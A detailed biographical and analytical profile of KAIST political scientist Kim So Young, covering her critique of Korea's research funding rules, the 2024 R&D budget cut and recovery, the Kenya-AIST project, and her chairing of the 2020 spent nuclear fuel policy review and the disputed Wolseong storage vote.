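# Kim So Young of KAIST: science policy, research governance and AI

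## Who is Kim So Young, and what posts has she held?

Kim So Young (김소영, also written So Young Kim or Kim So-young) is a political scientist in South Korea who studies how governments fund research, judge its results and regulate the technologies that come out of it. She is a professor in the Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy (STP) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a state-funded research university in Daejeon, and heads the university's International Office. Scientists abroad may know her from a 2022 article in *Nature* that criticised the way Korea funds research. In Korea, she chaired the government's review of policy on spent nuclear fuel. She also speaks and writes on AI and other emerging technologies. Two other Korean public figures share her name: an economist who served as a financial regulator, and a former Supreme Court justice.

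### Science policy and the school at KAIST

Science policy scholars study the decisions that surround research, including which fields get public money and who chooses them, how universities decide whom to promote, and what legislators take from expert testimony. Some work with budget and publication data, others with interviews and archives. STP accepts both approaches. In its *Mission Statement* for the school, KAIST promises a critical understanding of "evidence from numbers and narratives".

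The school takes students from the sciences, engineering, the humanities, the social sciences, medicine and law. Master's students take basic courses in public policy, political science, economics, cultural studies and history, and write a thesis within two years. Doctoral students have four years to write a dissertation. Graduates go on to work in academia, government, international organisations, charities, companies and journalism.

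The school's guest talks give a better idea of the range. KAIST's *Events* listings for the 2020–21 academic year include Hye Young You on witness testimony as a source of research for members of Congress and Dong-Young Kim on the role of experts in public policy. Seungmi Chung spoke that year on space flight and how it helped shape the picture of Korea's future. KAIST's posted programme for spring 2024 had sessions on semiconductor policy, North Korea's nuclear development and how early training teaches young scientists to take or avoid risks.

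Kim specialises in research and development (R&D) policy. KAIST's profile of her, *So Young Kim*, also lists the scientific workforce, basic science (research that aims at understanding, without a planned product or use), the governance of emerging technologies, and foreign aid for science as her specialities.

### Degrees and career

Kim completed her first degree, in English education, at Seoul National University in 1993 and stayed for a master's in political science, which she finished in 1996. She then went to Northwestern University in the United States as a Fulbright scholar, where she earned a Master of Science in social science methodology in 1999 and a doctorate in political science in 2004. The dates come from KAST's *So Young KIM*, her entry in the membership list of the Korean Academy of Science and Technology, and the subjects from Moon's July 2020 newspaper report, *New Chairperson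 of the Spent Nuclear Fuel Review Committee Appointed*. *So Young Kim*, a longer biography from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, adds that she specialised in international political economy (roughly, the politics of trade and finance between states) and in mathematical methods.

Her first jobs drew on the same training. From January to July 2004 she was a data archivist at the University of Chicago's Social Science Computing Center, and from that August until December 2006 she was an assistant professor of political science at Florida Atlantic University. She joined KAIST in February 2007 and has been on its faculty ever since. She was also a visiting professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the first half of 2012. Her publications cover both her original field and science policy. GESDA lists articles in *International Organization*, a journal of international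 relations, and in *Science and Public Policy* and *STI Policy Review*, as well as an edited volume on theories and issues in science and technology policy.

At KAIST she became head of STP. The academy's entry doesn't date the headship, but she held it in March 2019, when Times Higher Education's *KAIST passes on founding favour by establishing Kenyan university* (2019) quoted her under that title. She also directed KAIST's Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a post Moon already listed in July 2020. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a popular label for the current wave of AI, robotics and biotechnology. Her other KAIST posts dealt more with the university's internal affairs. She presided over the Women's Faculty Council, served as vice-president of the Faculty Council, directed a centre for "smart" research and education, and from February 2020 to February 2021 chaired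 the committee that produced KAIST's fiftieth-anniversary history.

Kim is currently KAIST's head of international cooperation (국제협력처장), according to the list of KAIST appointments of 27 July 2026 reproduced for ZDNet Korea in *KAIST Appointments* (Park, 2026). KAIST's English title for the job, Vice President of the International Office, suggests a slightly higher rank than the post has. In the Korean list, Kim is two tiers below the three vice presidents, who cover academic affairs, research and external affairs, and level with the heads of admissions, planning and research administration. KAIST's *International Relations Team*, part of her office, negotiates agreements with partner universities, hosts their delegations and runs student exchanges. Kim has also headed a sister unit, the Office of Global Initiative, which KAIST set up in 2019. Her *Message from the Head of the Office of Global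 Initiative* lists its tasks as overseas campuses, joint research projects with foreign partners and entrepreneurship teaching.

### Outside roles: government, associations, international bodies

Kim has managed staff and made decisions at KAIST, but almost all her work outside it has been advisory. She has advised very different kinds of organizations.

Most of her advisory work has been for government ministries. She sat on the National Science and Technology Vision Committee of the Ministry of Science and ICT, and on a ministry committee that advised on the five-year plan for the science and engineering workforce. She was also a member of the ministry's National R&D Evaluation Review Committee, according to GESDA, and of its National Research and Development Deliberation Council, according to Moon. Judging by their names, these last two bodies examined research programmes, so their opinions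 may have influenced the officials who set budgets. Neither biography says that they made final decisions, and she would have been one of several members. She also served on a university gender equality committee for the Ministry of Gender and Family.

The spent fuel committee, under the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, ran the public consultation as well as advising, but it could not decide where the fuel would go. The academy's entry lists her as chair from May 2019 to April 2021, but the starting date must be wrong, because Moon reported that the committee's ten members elected her on 1 July 2020, days after her predecessor resigned.

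Kim's most prominent advisory job came on 21 March 2024, when the Presidential Commission on National Integration opened a special committee on science and technology, with 14 members from universities, industry and research institutes and Kim as chair. President Yoon Suk-yeol had launched the commission in July 2022 to advise him on healing social divisions, and Lee, in *President's First Direct Committee 'Gukmin Tonghap Wiwonhoe' Officially Launched*, described it as the first advisory committee of his presidency. Asia Economy's *National Integration Committee Launches Special Task Force for Science and Technology Collaboration* attributes the special committee's creation to a shortage of scientific talent, as students avoided science and engineering and trained people left the country. Kim said at the launch that money and economic incentives would not be enough, and that researchers needed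 conditions that let them immerse themselves in creative and difficult work.

The proposals followed on 14 August. According to Asia Economy's *National Integration Committee* report of that day, the committee asked for a programme in which young scientists run their own projects from start to finish, and for larger monthly stipends for graduate students who work on state-funded research. The larger stipends were a response to the government's recent restructuring of its R&D budget, which had affected young researchers. The committee also wanted a legal status of "researcher" to make postdoctoral jobs at universities more secure, regular surveys of researchers' human rights, a stable budget for basic research, and quicker routes to residency and citizenship for foreign scientists. The ministries still had to review the proposals, and the president had the final say. Because the proposals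 came from a 14-member committee, they show the agenda Kim led better than they show her personal views.

Kim has also held posts in associations of scientists, which can lobby and speak publicly for their members but have no share in the government's decisions. Since January 2019 she has directed the policy institute of the Korea Federation of Women's Science and Technology Associations, and she chaired the federation's committee on long-term policy planning. She had a leading role in the Fourth Industrial Revolution network of the larger Korea Federation of Science and Technology Societies. GESDA records that she was elected co-representative of the Coalition for Citizen Science and Society, a non-profit that works on public engagement in science.

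Abroad, Kim was a member of one of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils from August 2016 to August 2018. The councils are expert groups that hold discussions and publish but have no regulatory power. KAIST's profile also lists consulting or advisory work on aid for science and on emerging technologies for the World Bank, the African Development Bank, the World Health Organization, several United Nations agencies and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

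Most of her awards come from institutions she has served. KAIST honoured her for university service in 2010 and for international collaboration in 2018. In 2019, the science committee of the National Assembly, Korea's parliament, gave her an award for service to science and technology, and in 2024 the science minister gave her one for "national strategic technology".

### The institute in Kenya

Kim's hardest test as an organiser has been the Kenya Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (Kenya-AIST), a graduate university on the KAIST model at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. The Export-Import Bank of Korea, a state bank, financed it with a soft loan to Kenya, which Times Higher Education put at $95 million in 2019 and Korea's ambassador, Kang (2026), in *Kenya AIST expected to become a strong model of partnership*, put at about $100 million. Kim carried out a feasibility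 study for the bank and from January 2019 coordinated KAIST's share of the work, which was to design the curricula of six departments and help train the first staff and recruit students. She told Times Higher Education that it should be "Kenya's university", not a branch campus, that Seoul had chosen a loan over a grant so that Kenya would own the project, and that a graduate school would not take undergraduates away from existing Kenyan universities. The project fell years behind schedule. Asian Scientist's *KAIST And Kenya Partner On Education, R&D* (2019) reported that the institute would be in place by 2021, and 200 students were due to start in 2022. Kenya only established it in law that year, as a college of an existing university, according to Mulwa (2026), in *History as the first-ever postgraduate only university opens in Konza City*. In June 2024 the Office of the President of Kenya,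 in its *PRESIDENT RUTO* statement, still promised that it would open that year. The campus was handed over in April 2025, and the institute received its charter, which lets it run its own affairs, on 14 May 2026, when it still had no students. Kangero, in *KAIST University to start admissions following recent charter award*, reported that admissions would begin between July and September 2026, with a planned first intake of 110 master's and 24 doctoral students on full scholarships. Kim had said in 2019 that opening the university would not count as success, and that the true measure was whether it took a central role in research and teaching, which it is too early to judge.

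### How Korea organises public research

Korea spends about five per cent of its GDP on research and development, by Kang's figures, which puts it second in the OECD after Israel. Companies account for most of that. The public part runs mainly through the science ministry, which also makes most AI policy and whose minister is also deputy prime minister (Koo, *KAIST launches AI college to train next generation of industry-ready talent*, June 2026). Professors apply for grants to the National Research Foundation, a funding agency that chooses most academic projects for the ministry. Another agency, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning, assesses the programmes. The foundation has paid Kim to identify strategic areas in basic research, and the institute has paid her to measure the social effects of public R&D.

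The money goes to two main sorts of public institution, one of which is the university. KAIST is one of four science and technology institutes that stand apart from the ordinary national universities. UNIST, the member of the group in Ulsan, reported that the four presented a joint reform plan to a committee under the presidential advisory council on science, and that a senior science ministry official chaired the committee. KAIST's board chooses the university's president, but the education and science ministers must approve the choice, according to *Prof. Lee Kwang-hyung to become KAIST's 17th president* (Jun, 2021). A KAIST professor who criticises the science ministry's funding rules is therefore criticising a body with power over her own employer.

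The other sort is the government research institute, which employs full-time researchers and doesn't teach undergraduates. The National Research Council of Science and Technology supports 23 of them, according to Asia Economy's *Former People Power Party Lawmaker Kim Young-sik Appointed Chairman* (2024). For years these institutes have worked under the Project-Based System (PBS), in which they compete for projects and use the money they win to cover part of their costs, including salaries. The alternative is a block grant, which an institution can spend as it chooses.

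Korea is now moving the institutes off PBS, but what should replace it is still in dispute. *Government Institutes Should Shift to a PM System* (Park, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Lee Min-hyung of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a government think tank, argued at the National Assembly for putting project managers in charge of research and expanding the institutes' regional branches. *The Golden Time for the Post-PBS Transition Must Not Be Missed* (Park, 2026) covers another forum at the National Assembly that September, where Kim Sung-soo of Yonsei University urged the government and parliament to give the new "strategic research projects" a proper legal and institutional basis in the 2027 budget.

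## What does she say is wrong with how Korea funds and judges research?

Kim set out her main criticism of Korean research policy in *To boost South Korea's basic science, look to values, not just budgets*, an article in *Nature* (volume 606, page 229). She argued that Korea now spends enough on basic science but still funds and judges it under rules built for applied research. Those rules reward a steady flow of papers, so researchers avoid questions that might take years to answer. The article came out in June 2022, a month after President Yoon Suk-yeol took office. By then, Kim was one of several advisers to his government on how to divide the research budget.

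### More money under the old rules

Kim's account starts after the Korean War ended in 1953. The country rebuilt by developing technologies that were already profitable, and its economy grew very fast in the 1970s and 1980s. By the late 1980s policymakers and scientists wanted Korea to move from imitating foreign companies to producing original research, and a 1989 law set up government funding for basic science. The table below gives Kim's figures for the growth of the ministry's basic-science research centres since then, with the last row and last column calculated from them.

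| | 1990 | 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres | 13 | 122 | 9-fold |
| Annual funding (millions of 2020 dollars) | 2.2 | 147 | 67-fold |
| Funding per centre (millions of 2020 dollars) | 0.17 | 1.2 | 7-fold |

The new centres account for only part of the rise. At the 1990 rate per centre, all 122 would have cost about $21 million in 2020. The other $126 million paid for larger average budgets. Kim states the amounts in 2020 dollars, so inflation doesn't explain the difference. A few centres may have been rich and many poor, but Korea clearly did more than fund additional centres at the same low level.

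Under President Moon Jae-in, basic research funding as a whole also grew, from roughly $1.07 billion in 2017 to $2.1 billion in 2022. Yet no Korean scientist had won a Nobel prize, and Kim judged the country less productive in basic science than it could be, despite its strength in chemistry and materials science. She blamed habits left over from Korea's years of catching up. Funders still preferred small pilot projects to large risky ones, and cared more about avoiding losses than about what a project might achieve. Korea had tried several times to copy DARPA, the US defence agency known for funding high-risk research, and planned another version for January 2023, but Kim saw "little stomach for risk" in practice.

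### How the rules affect a researcher

Kim says almost every Korean university scores academics on the number of papers they publish in a review period and requires a certain score for promotion. Most grants to individual researchers last one to three years, and evaluations are annual. A university can't easily relax these rules for its staff, because the government also evaluates universities every year and funds them through competitive contracts. Universities rarely have block grants or similar money to support researchers between project grants. Kim concedes that other countries also discourage risky work, but she calls Korea's rules extreme.

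An invented example shows how the rules combine. A newly hired physicist wants to build a detector for a rare kind of particle decay. It will take four years to build and produce its first result in year five. She wins a three-year grant, and each year her university counts no papers from the project. When the grant runs out, the detector is unfinished and she has to compete for another grant against people who can list publications. If she loses, the university has no money of its own to keep her technician for two more years. She may instead win and publish one important paper in year five. If her university asks for ten papers in five years, she will be nine short, while a colleague who published two papers a year on small variations of a known measurement will have met the requirement.

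The physicist can see all this before she starts, so it makes sense for her to choose a project like her colleague's. Because she never proposes the detector, no record lists it as a failure.

### How good is the evidence?

Kim's claim is hard to prove because nobody can count the projects that researchers decided not to propose. She relies on interviews with scores of Korean scientists. In the year before the article, she asked some researchers how the doubling of funds under Moon had affected them, and almost all said it had made no difference to what they could accomplish. The basic scientists she interviewed overwhelmingly preferred small, stable grants to bigger, less stable ones. She doesn't report how many people she asked, how she chose them or what the questions were. A one-page opinion article has little room for these details, but without them readers can't tell whether the answers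 are typical. Scientists also have an obvious interest in money with fewer conditions.

Others had noticed the problem before her, and before Moon's budgets. Lee, Kiwan Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Can Bureaucrats Stimulate High-Risk High-Payoff Research?*, described "a rising concern" about what Korean researchers were contributing, given that the country spent a larger share of its GDP on research than any other. Park, Kim Hae-do and Jang (2017), in *40 Years of Korea's Basic Research*, wrote that university researchers kept reporting little benefit from the growth in government spending. This complaint may have a simpler cause than the rules on papers. Asia Economy reported in 2022 that the government was supporting a growing number of young university researchers. If the extra money goes to new recipients, existing grant holders will notice little change.

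Nobel prizes are a crude measure. There are only a few each year, in a few fields, and they often come decades after the discovery, so a country that passed its first law on basic science in 1989 could be doing well and still have none. Korea's lack of one in 2022 is almost no evidence about the effect of a budget that started to double in 2017. The prize did help the article reach more people, and Asia Economy's report for Korean readers, *Korean Scientist Laments "Our Country Can't Win a Nobel Prize"* (2022), put it in the headline. Citation data looked better for Korea, with the number of Korean entries on Clarivate's annual list of about 6,000 highly cited researchers rising from 45 in 2019 to 55 in 2021, according to Asia Economy. But citations favour topics that many people already work on, so they don't show whether Korean scientists were taking more risks. A better test would compare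 researchers on long grants with similar applicants who narrowly missed getting one.

Kim acknowledges that universities count papers to be fair and to discourage favouritism. A candidate without a powerful mentor can point to a score that nobody can dispute. If senior colleagues judged the quality of the work instead, many of them would know the candidate, especially in a small field. Kim argues that the harm outweighs this benefit, because the scores push academics into low-risk, short-term work. The biggest gap in her case is that she doesn't propose another protection against favouritism.

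On accountability, Kim writes that scientists owe taxpayers an explanation of how they spend public money, but that the government should look for financial and cultural returns "over all projects and over the long term". A funder that expects most bold projects to fail and a few to make up for the rest can't sensibly judge each one every year. The OECD has made a related suggestion that Korea take "a portfolio management approach" to research funding. Funders would still need to distinguish bold projects that are progressing slowly from those that aren't progressing at all, and Kim doesn't say how.

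### Her academic studies

Kim's academic papers use larger and better-documented data than the *Nature* article, but they answer different questions. She has written little on research ethics or misconduct as such. Her closest work is *The Ethos of Science and Its Correlates* (2018), a survey study of 633 Korean scientists. It measured their support for four norms that the sociologist Robert Merton attributed to science:

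- communalism: findings belong to the whole community
- universalism: a claim's merit doesn't depend on who makes it
- disinterestedness: scientists don't work for personal gain
- organised scepticism: scientists test every claim before accepting it

Korea suited the study because many of its academics had become alert to ethical problems after the scandal over Hwang Woo-suk, who fabricated results on cloned human stem cells. Support for communalism depended strongly on professional conditions, including how much funding scientists had, the size of their professional networks and their involvement in non-academic affairs. The study presented this as confirming a growing worry that commercial interests weaken the sharing of results, though a survey can't show that funding changed anyone's values. An earlier survey of 684 scientists at universities and government institutes, *Norms and Values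 of Korean Scientific Community* (2008), found that they tended to reject communalism and disinterestedness and to regard secrecy as legitimate.

In *Government R&D funding in economic downturns* (2014), Kim examined how stable government research funding was in 21 OECD countries from 1981 to 2011. The paper starts from the idea that people and governments think less far ahead when the economy is uncertain, which harms research that needs long commitments. She used a theory that sorts rich economies by how firms, banks and workers deal with each other. In "coordinated" economies such as Germany, they rely more on long-term relationships than on open markets. Government research funding in those countries moved against the business cycle, holding up or rising when the economy weakened. Pellens and colleagues later named the paper among the few on the subject. In *Public R&D Investment in Economic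 Crises* (2024), they studied 29 OECD countries from 1995 to 2019 and found that public research spending on average rises and falls with the economy, although the leading innovators increase it in recessions.

### The 2024 budget cut

A year after Kim's article, Korea made its funding much less stable. In June 2023 Yoon told officials to reconsider state research projects from scratch and root out what he called a cartel protecting its own interests. That August the government proposed cutting the 2024 budget for the main research programmes by 13.9 per cent, to 21.5 trillion won. The Korea Times (2023) reported that this would be the first cut to the national research budget in three decades. In December the National Assembly approved a 14.7 per cent cut to the research budget.

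The government defended the cuts by saying that the spending had been inefficient. Park Yun-kyu, a vice science minister, told foreign correspondents this in October 2023 and predicted a rebound in 2025 and 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea's capability in AI after R&D budget cuts*. Even funding for AI research at the state institutes was due to fall by more than a quarter, from 95.2 to 68.4 billion won. The evidence that the government searched carefully for waste is weak. At a parliamentary audit in October 2025, the science minister confirmed that the presidential office had first lowered the budget to 10 trillion won and then restored it in steps, according to Asia Economy's *No Jongmyeon Unveils the Truth Behind R&D Budget Cuts*. That minister served the next government, which had reason to blame its predecessor, but his account suggests that the presidential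 office set the total before any review of projects.

Kim wanted steadier funding and less counting of research output, though her article could look like support for the cut because she had also said that Korea got too little for its money. The government instead planned to end "underperforming" projects, which it would judge by papers in leading journals and patent applications. The Korea Times reported that Hartmut Michel, who shared the 1988 Nobel prize in chemistry, objected to judging researchers by such counts.

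The cut also hit projects in progress. In February 2024 two Korean physicists, Bongjae Kim and Ara Go, warned in *R&D budget cut could be the final straw for South Korea's young scientists* that early-career researchers would suffer most because they already lacked money and secure jobs. The government said it was moving funds to young researchers. Asia Economy's *Domestic Scientists Contribute to Nature* reports the physicists' reply that support for young scientists' new projects had gone up, but existing projects had lost 10 per cent of their funding. They and others had stopped recruiting students or cancelled equipment orders. Times Higher Education's *Korean PhD overwork culture 'getting worse' as research cuts bite* described low pay adding to discontent in laboratories that already expected very long hours.

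Kim may have commented on the cut in the Korean press, but she didn't address it directly in her best-known statements from the period. The special committee she chaired in 2024 came closest when it asked for a stable basic science budget, a request that fits her 2022 argument.

### Recovery, AI and the rules she criticised

The money came back quickly. In mid-2024 the government planned 24.8 trillion won for the main programmes in 2025, slightly more than in 2023. The chemist Lee Deok-hwan argued in Asia Economy's *Healing for Scientists and Engineers Is More Urgent Than Increasing the R&D Budget* that the amount was not the problem, and that an increase meant nothing unless the government also worked to restore the honour of scientists it had called a cartel. Growth sped up after Lee Jae-myung replaced Yoon in June 2025. The total reached 35.5 trillion won for 2026, and on 2 December 2026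 parliament approved 39.4 trillion for 2027, 11 per cent more, according to *Next Year's Government R&D Budget Confirmed at 39.4 Trillion Won* (Jeong, 2026). *Basic Research Restored, Early-Career Selection Rate Up* (Jeong, 2026) reports that 24 per cent of young researchers' applications for individual basic research grants succeeded in 2026, up from 13 per cent the year before, with almost the same number of applications.

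No law prevents another cut. A bill from July 2025 would require the government only to "endeavour" to spend at least 5 per cent of its budget on research, and it was still in committee in November 2026. The government's proposal for 2027 came to about 4.8 per cent. Jeong (2026) explains in *Aftermath of the R&D Budget Cut* that the promise not to cut ongoing projects is an understanding among ministries.

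AI leads the new priorities. Lee In-hee (2026), in *Aiming for the AI Top Three*, reported a national plan to invest more than 200 trillion won in research over five years and make Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The 2027 budget has 4 trillion won for AI and 3.6 trillion for basic research. According to The Korea Times' *AI-driven innovation at forefront in 2027 gov't R&D policy vision*, the science ministry said in March 2026 that it would shorten projects that apply AI across the economy, to "deliver early results". Kim's objection was about basic science, so it doesn't apply to short projects in applied AI. It applies more directly to the ministry's plan for AI in science, the *K-Moonshot* strategy (2026), which aims to double research productivity by 2030. The measure is Korea's share of the most-cited one per cent of papers, and the target is to raise it from 4.1 to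 8.2 per cent. This rewards influence over volume, but it is still a numerical target due in only a few years. Researchers in the basic research programme normally choose their own topics, but the ministry has added projects that use AI to the programme for 2027, as Song (2026) reported in *AI to Tackle Scientific Challenges in Individual Basic Research*.

Some of the rules Kim criticised are now changing. From 2027 the ministry will stop asking for the number of papers and patents in interim and final reports on basic research projects, according to Jeong (2026), in *Next Year's Basic Research Programme Provisionally 2.91 Trillion Won*. The stated reason is that papers and proposals are multiplying worldwide, and there is no sign that Kim's article prompted the decision. The ministry will also offer 100 ten-year grants to promising early-career researchers at regional universities, with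 about 300 million won for equipment in the first year and 150 million in each of the next nine. These grants make up less than 2 per cent of the 5,318 new individual grants planned for the year. Some programmes still use three-year terms, including the National Research Foundation's 2026 programme with Germany. The 2027 budget also introduces block funding for universities, one of the tools Kim had said they lacked.

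The physicist in the invented example would have a better chance in 2027 if she worked outside the capital region and won one of the 100 long grants. She could report that she had published no papers for three years and still keep her technician. But her university could refuse to promote her in year five, because the ministry's new report forms don't change how universities score their own staff.

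## What happened when she chaired the review of spent nuclear fuel policy?

In July 2020 Kim took charge of a public consultation that was close to collapse. Its committee had to advise the government on where Korea should eventually put its spent nuclear fuel, and on whether the Wolseong nuclear plant, in the south-eastern city of Gyeongju, could build more storage in the meantime. Within three weeks a panel of residents backed the new storage by 118 to 16, and the government approved it in August. Opponents said the organisers had picked the panel unfairly and ignored people in the neighbouring city of Ulsan. The committee's long-term advice took longer to have any effect, but much of it matches a law that came into force in September 2025.

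### Full stores and no repository

Spent fuel comes out of a reactor hot and highly radioactive. Operators first keep it in pools of water, which cool it and block the radiation, and can later move it into dry metal or concrete containers. The permanent solution would be to bury it in stable rock about 500 metres down, but Korea has no such repository, so the fuel stays at the power plants. The government has tried nine times since 1983 to find a site. The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Hyunkwon Kim, First Chairman of the High-level Radioactive Waste Committee* (2026) attributes the failures to a lack of public agreement and trust, not to technical problems.

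Wolseong was the first plant to run short of storage space for spent fuel. Its heavy-water reactors produce much more of it than the type at Korea's other plants. Moon reported in *Expansion Deliberation Process, 150 Citizen Participants OT on 27th* that by June 2020 Wolseong's older concrete canisters were full and its MACSTOR, a denser dry store, was 95.4 per cent full. The review committee expected the space to run out in March 2022. An extension would take 19 months to build, so the operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), had to start in August 2020 or risk shutting down units 2 to 4. Those three reactors supplied 21.9 per cent of the electricity in Daegu and the surrounding province.

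Opponents had reasons to distrust this deadline. In its 2016 plan, the government expected Wolseong's stores to fill up in 2019, but later estimates moved the date to the end of 2021 and then to March 2022. Gyeongju had also agreed in a 2005 referendum to host Korea's repository for less radioactive waste, on the understanding that no spent fuel facilities would follow. Lee Heon-seok, an anti-nuclear campaigner, wrote for a National Assembly forum in July 2019 that the law on the 2005 project restricted "facilities related to spent fuel" in the city, but that the restriction did not cover MACSTOR because the government classed it as part of the power plant. He also pointed out that the extension would keep the reactors running for only six to eight more years, while the store was designed to last 50.

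### A committee of neutral experts

In a public deliberation, selected citizens study an issue, discuss it and give an opinion meant to inform a decision. Korea's best-known case is the 2017 panel on Shin Kori 5 and 6, two reactors that were about 30 per cent complete when President Moon Jae-in halted the work. The government appointed a committee with no stake in the matter to run the process. The panel voted by 59.5 per cent to resume construction, and the president said he would respect the result, according to a statement from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body (*South Korean public gives strong support for construction of new reactors*, 2017). Ministries and local governments then copied the format for other disputes.

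South Korea had already held one consultation on spent fuel, from 2013 to 2015. Six of its 15 members resigned, two of them before it started. The resulting 2016 plan included more storage at the plants, although all five plant areas had rejected further spent fuel facilities or refused to discuss them. President Moon's government agreed to start again. To avoid another dispute over the rules, the industry ministry first set up a preparation group in May 2018. The plant areas nominated five of its 15 members, the government four, and environmental groups and the nuclear industry three each.

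Lee Sang-hong, an environmental campaigner from Gyeongju who sat in the group, described its work at the same 2019 forum. In six months the members agreed on 27 questions and their order, with national policy first and storage at each plant afterwards. They couldn't agree on who should run the review. The eight local and environmental members wanted a committee with the same mix of members as the group, while others preferred neutral experts. The ministry chose the experts. Lee Heon-seok wrote that the government feared interested parties would walk out and break up the committee. He argued that the committee might survive without them, but its result would carry less weight.

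The Spent Nuclear Fuel Management Policy Review Committee began work on 29 May 2019 with 15 members and an initial term of one year. The ministry kept the decision on Wolseong's storage. The mayor in each plant area was to set up a separate body to organise the local consultation. Anti-nuclear groups protested on the day the committee started and refused to take part in its discussions.

### Jeong resigns and Kim takes over

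A year later, two members had resigned and two more had long since stopped attending. On 24 June 2020, six of the nine members at a meeting wanted to continue as planned. The other three did not, including the chair, Jeong Jeong-hwa, who announced his resignation two days later.

Jeong said he could no longer guarantee basic principles such as fairness and representativeness, as Moon reported in *Jeong Jeonghwa, Chair of the Used Nuclear Fuel Review Committee, Resigns*. The committee had failed to assemble an expert panel for the first national discussion, and conflict between residents had forced it to cancel local briefings near Wolseong three times. Jeong mostly blamed the ministry, which was in charge of nuclear industry policy and had not convinced opponents that it wanted more than a quick extension at Wolseong. He proposed a new committee that included the interested parties and answered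 to the president or prime minister, and he asked the anti-nuclear groups to take part in good faith if it was formed.

According to Kim Bo-kyung, in *Ministry of Industry*, the ministry replied the same day that the Radioactive Waste Management Act put the committee's functions and term under the industry minister. This explains why the ministry was in charge, but not why opponents should have trusted it. The ministry had a stronger argument when it replied that groups that demanded deliberation and then stayed away from it were contradicting themselves.

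The remaining members elected Kim chair on 1 July. She had probably sat on the committee from the start, which would explain the wrong date in her academy entry. The national panel had been at work since May, and the Wolseong panel had held its first session four days before her election. Kim chose to finish both procedures.

### The vote at Wolseong

The organisers surveyed 3,000 people in Gyeongju, 2,000 of them in the three townships nearest the plant. This gave them 722 candidates, from whom they drew 150 panellists and 15 reserves by lottery on 22 June. In the end 145 people took part.

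After an orientation on 27 June, the panellists studied at home for three weeks, using written materials and online lectures from the committee. The committee contacted people who fell behind so that everyone would finish the course. The panellists then held discussions on 18 and 19 July. The share of correct answers about temporary storage in their knowledge tests rose from 45.5 to 86.9 per cent, according to Moon, in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*.

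Support for the extension among the 145 panel members rose from 58.6 per cent at the orientation to 80 per cent when the discussion opened and 81.4 per cent when it closed. In the final survey, 118 people were in favour, 16 were opposed and 11 were undecided. Most of the change came from the 48 people who were undecided at first, 35 of whom ended up in favour. The committee told Moon (*Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*) that support was at least 65 per cent in every age, gender, occupation, education and income group it compared.

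Almost all of the shift happened before the panellists met to debate. Some of them may have talked to family and neighbours, but the materials and lectures are the most likely cause, so the value of the vote depends heavily on how balanced these were. The boycott made balance harder to ensure because it removed the people with the most reason to look for gaps. Although 91 per cent of the panel were satisfied with the process, this doesn't show that the materials and lectures were balanced, since panellists could only judge the arguments they had heard.

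The preparation group had agreed to settle national policy first because it would determine how long fuel had to stay at the plants. But the national panel's final survey took place on 2 August, two weeks after the Wolseong vote. Gyeongju residents therefore had to decide on temporary storage before the committee had any advice on where the fuel would go next.

### Ulsan, the panel list and the criminal complaint

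On 23 July, a coalition of about 90 civic groups, unions and parties in Ulsan demanded that the government annul the process. Kim answered the coalition and other critics at an online briefing on 26 August, six days after the government approved the extension. Moon reported her replies in *Review Committee*.

On Ulsan, she said that the preparation group had considered several options and decided to consult residents of the Wolseong area. This contradicts Lee Sang-hong, who wrote the year before that the group never agreed on the area. Its eight local and environmental members wanted to consult the host municipality and the emergency planning zone, which extends 20 to 30 kilometres from a plant and, at Wolseong, reaches into Ulsan. The three industry members wanted a radius of five kilometres. Consulting Ulsan might not have changed the decision, because even the majority's plan gave the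 host municipality's view the most weight in a disagreement. But it would have shown how far opinion in Ulsan differed from opinion in Gyeongju.

Kim also said that the committee had written to civic groups in Ulsan that spring, but the groups had boycotted the whole process. That explains the groups' absence, but the committee could have surveyed ordinary residents of Ulsan without their help, as it did in Gyeongju. Kim accepted that Ulsan's citizens were stakeholders and said that discussions on how to gather their opinions were continuing.

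The dispute over the panel began on 25 August, when Ryu Ho-jung of the left-wing Justice Party published a list and said that 21 of the 145 panellists had a stake in the result, for example as employees of KHNP's partner companies or suppliers. Critics also alleged that the organisers had deliberately left out opponents. Lee Yun-seok, the committee's spokesman, said the committee had excluded all related persons, including KHNP employees and their families, from the original pool of 3,000. He added that the other panellists would have noticed anyone who slipped through, but this argument is weak because a supplier's employee could easily take part without mentioning the job.

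Even if Ryu's figure of 21 was right, the result would have been the same. If all 21 voted in favour, removing them leaves 97 supporters out of 124, or 78 per cent. The charge that opponents were kept out is more serious. An investigator would need to test it by comparing the people who volunteered with those the organisers accepted, because a recount would cover only people who were let in.

Kim said that any distortion would have come to light when a verification committee examined the process. She called the process "not perfect" but denied any distortion or unfairness. The committee then put the panel survey and other materials on its website. On 6 October, opponents from Gyeongju and Ulsan asked prosecutors in Seoul to punish those responsible at the ministry, the committee and the local body. Park, in *Wolseong Nuclear Power Plant 'MACSTOR Expansion Consultative Group' Launched*, reported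 their allegation that officials had manipulated the survey to produce a majority. The complaint has no known outcome.

### The national panel and the final advice

The national consultation was larger and less heated. From 17 April 2020 the committee surveyed 20,009 people. From those willing to take part, it chose 549 to match the population by region, gender and age. These participants studied online, heard expert presentations and panel debates, and attended two rounds of discussion. The committee published videos of the experts but kept the citizens' discussions private to protect the participants from outside pressure.

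Moon's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"* gives the results of the fourth and last survey. In it, 63.6 per cent of the panel preferred to move fuel from all the plants to a single interim store and later bury it in a permanent repository on the same site, up from 38.9 per cent in the second survey. To pick the site, 80.1 per cent wanted a scientific assessment followed by the consent of a majority of local residents. Support was clearest, at 91.9 per cent, for a new spent fuel committee separate from the existing Nuclear Promotion Committee.

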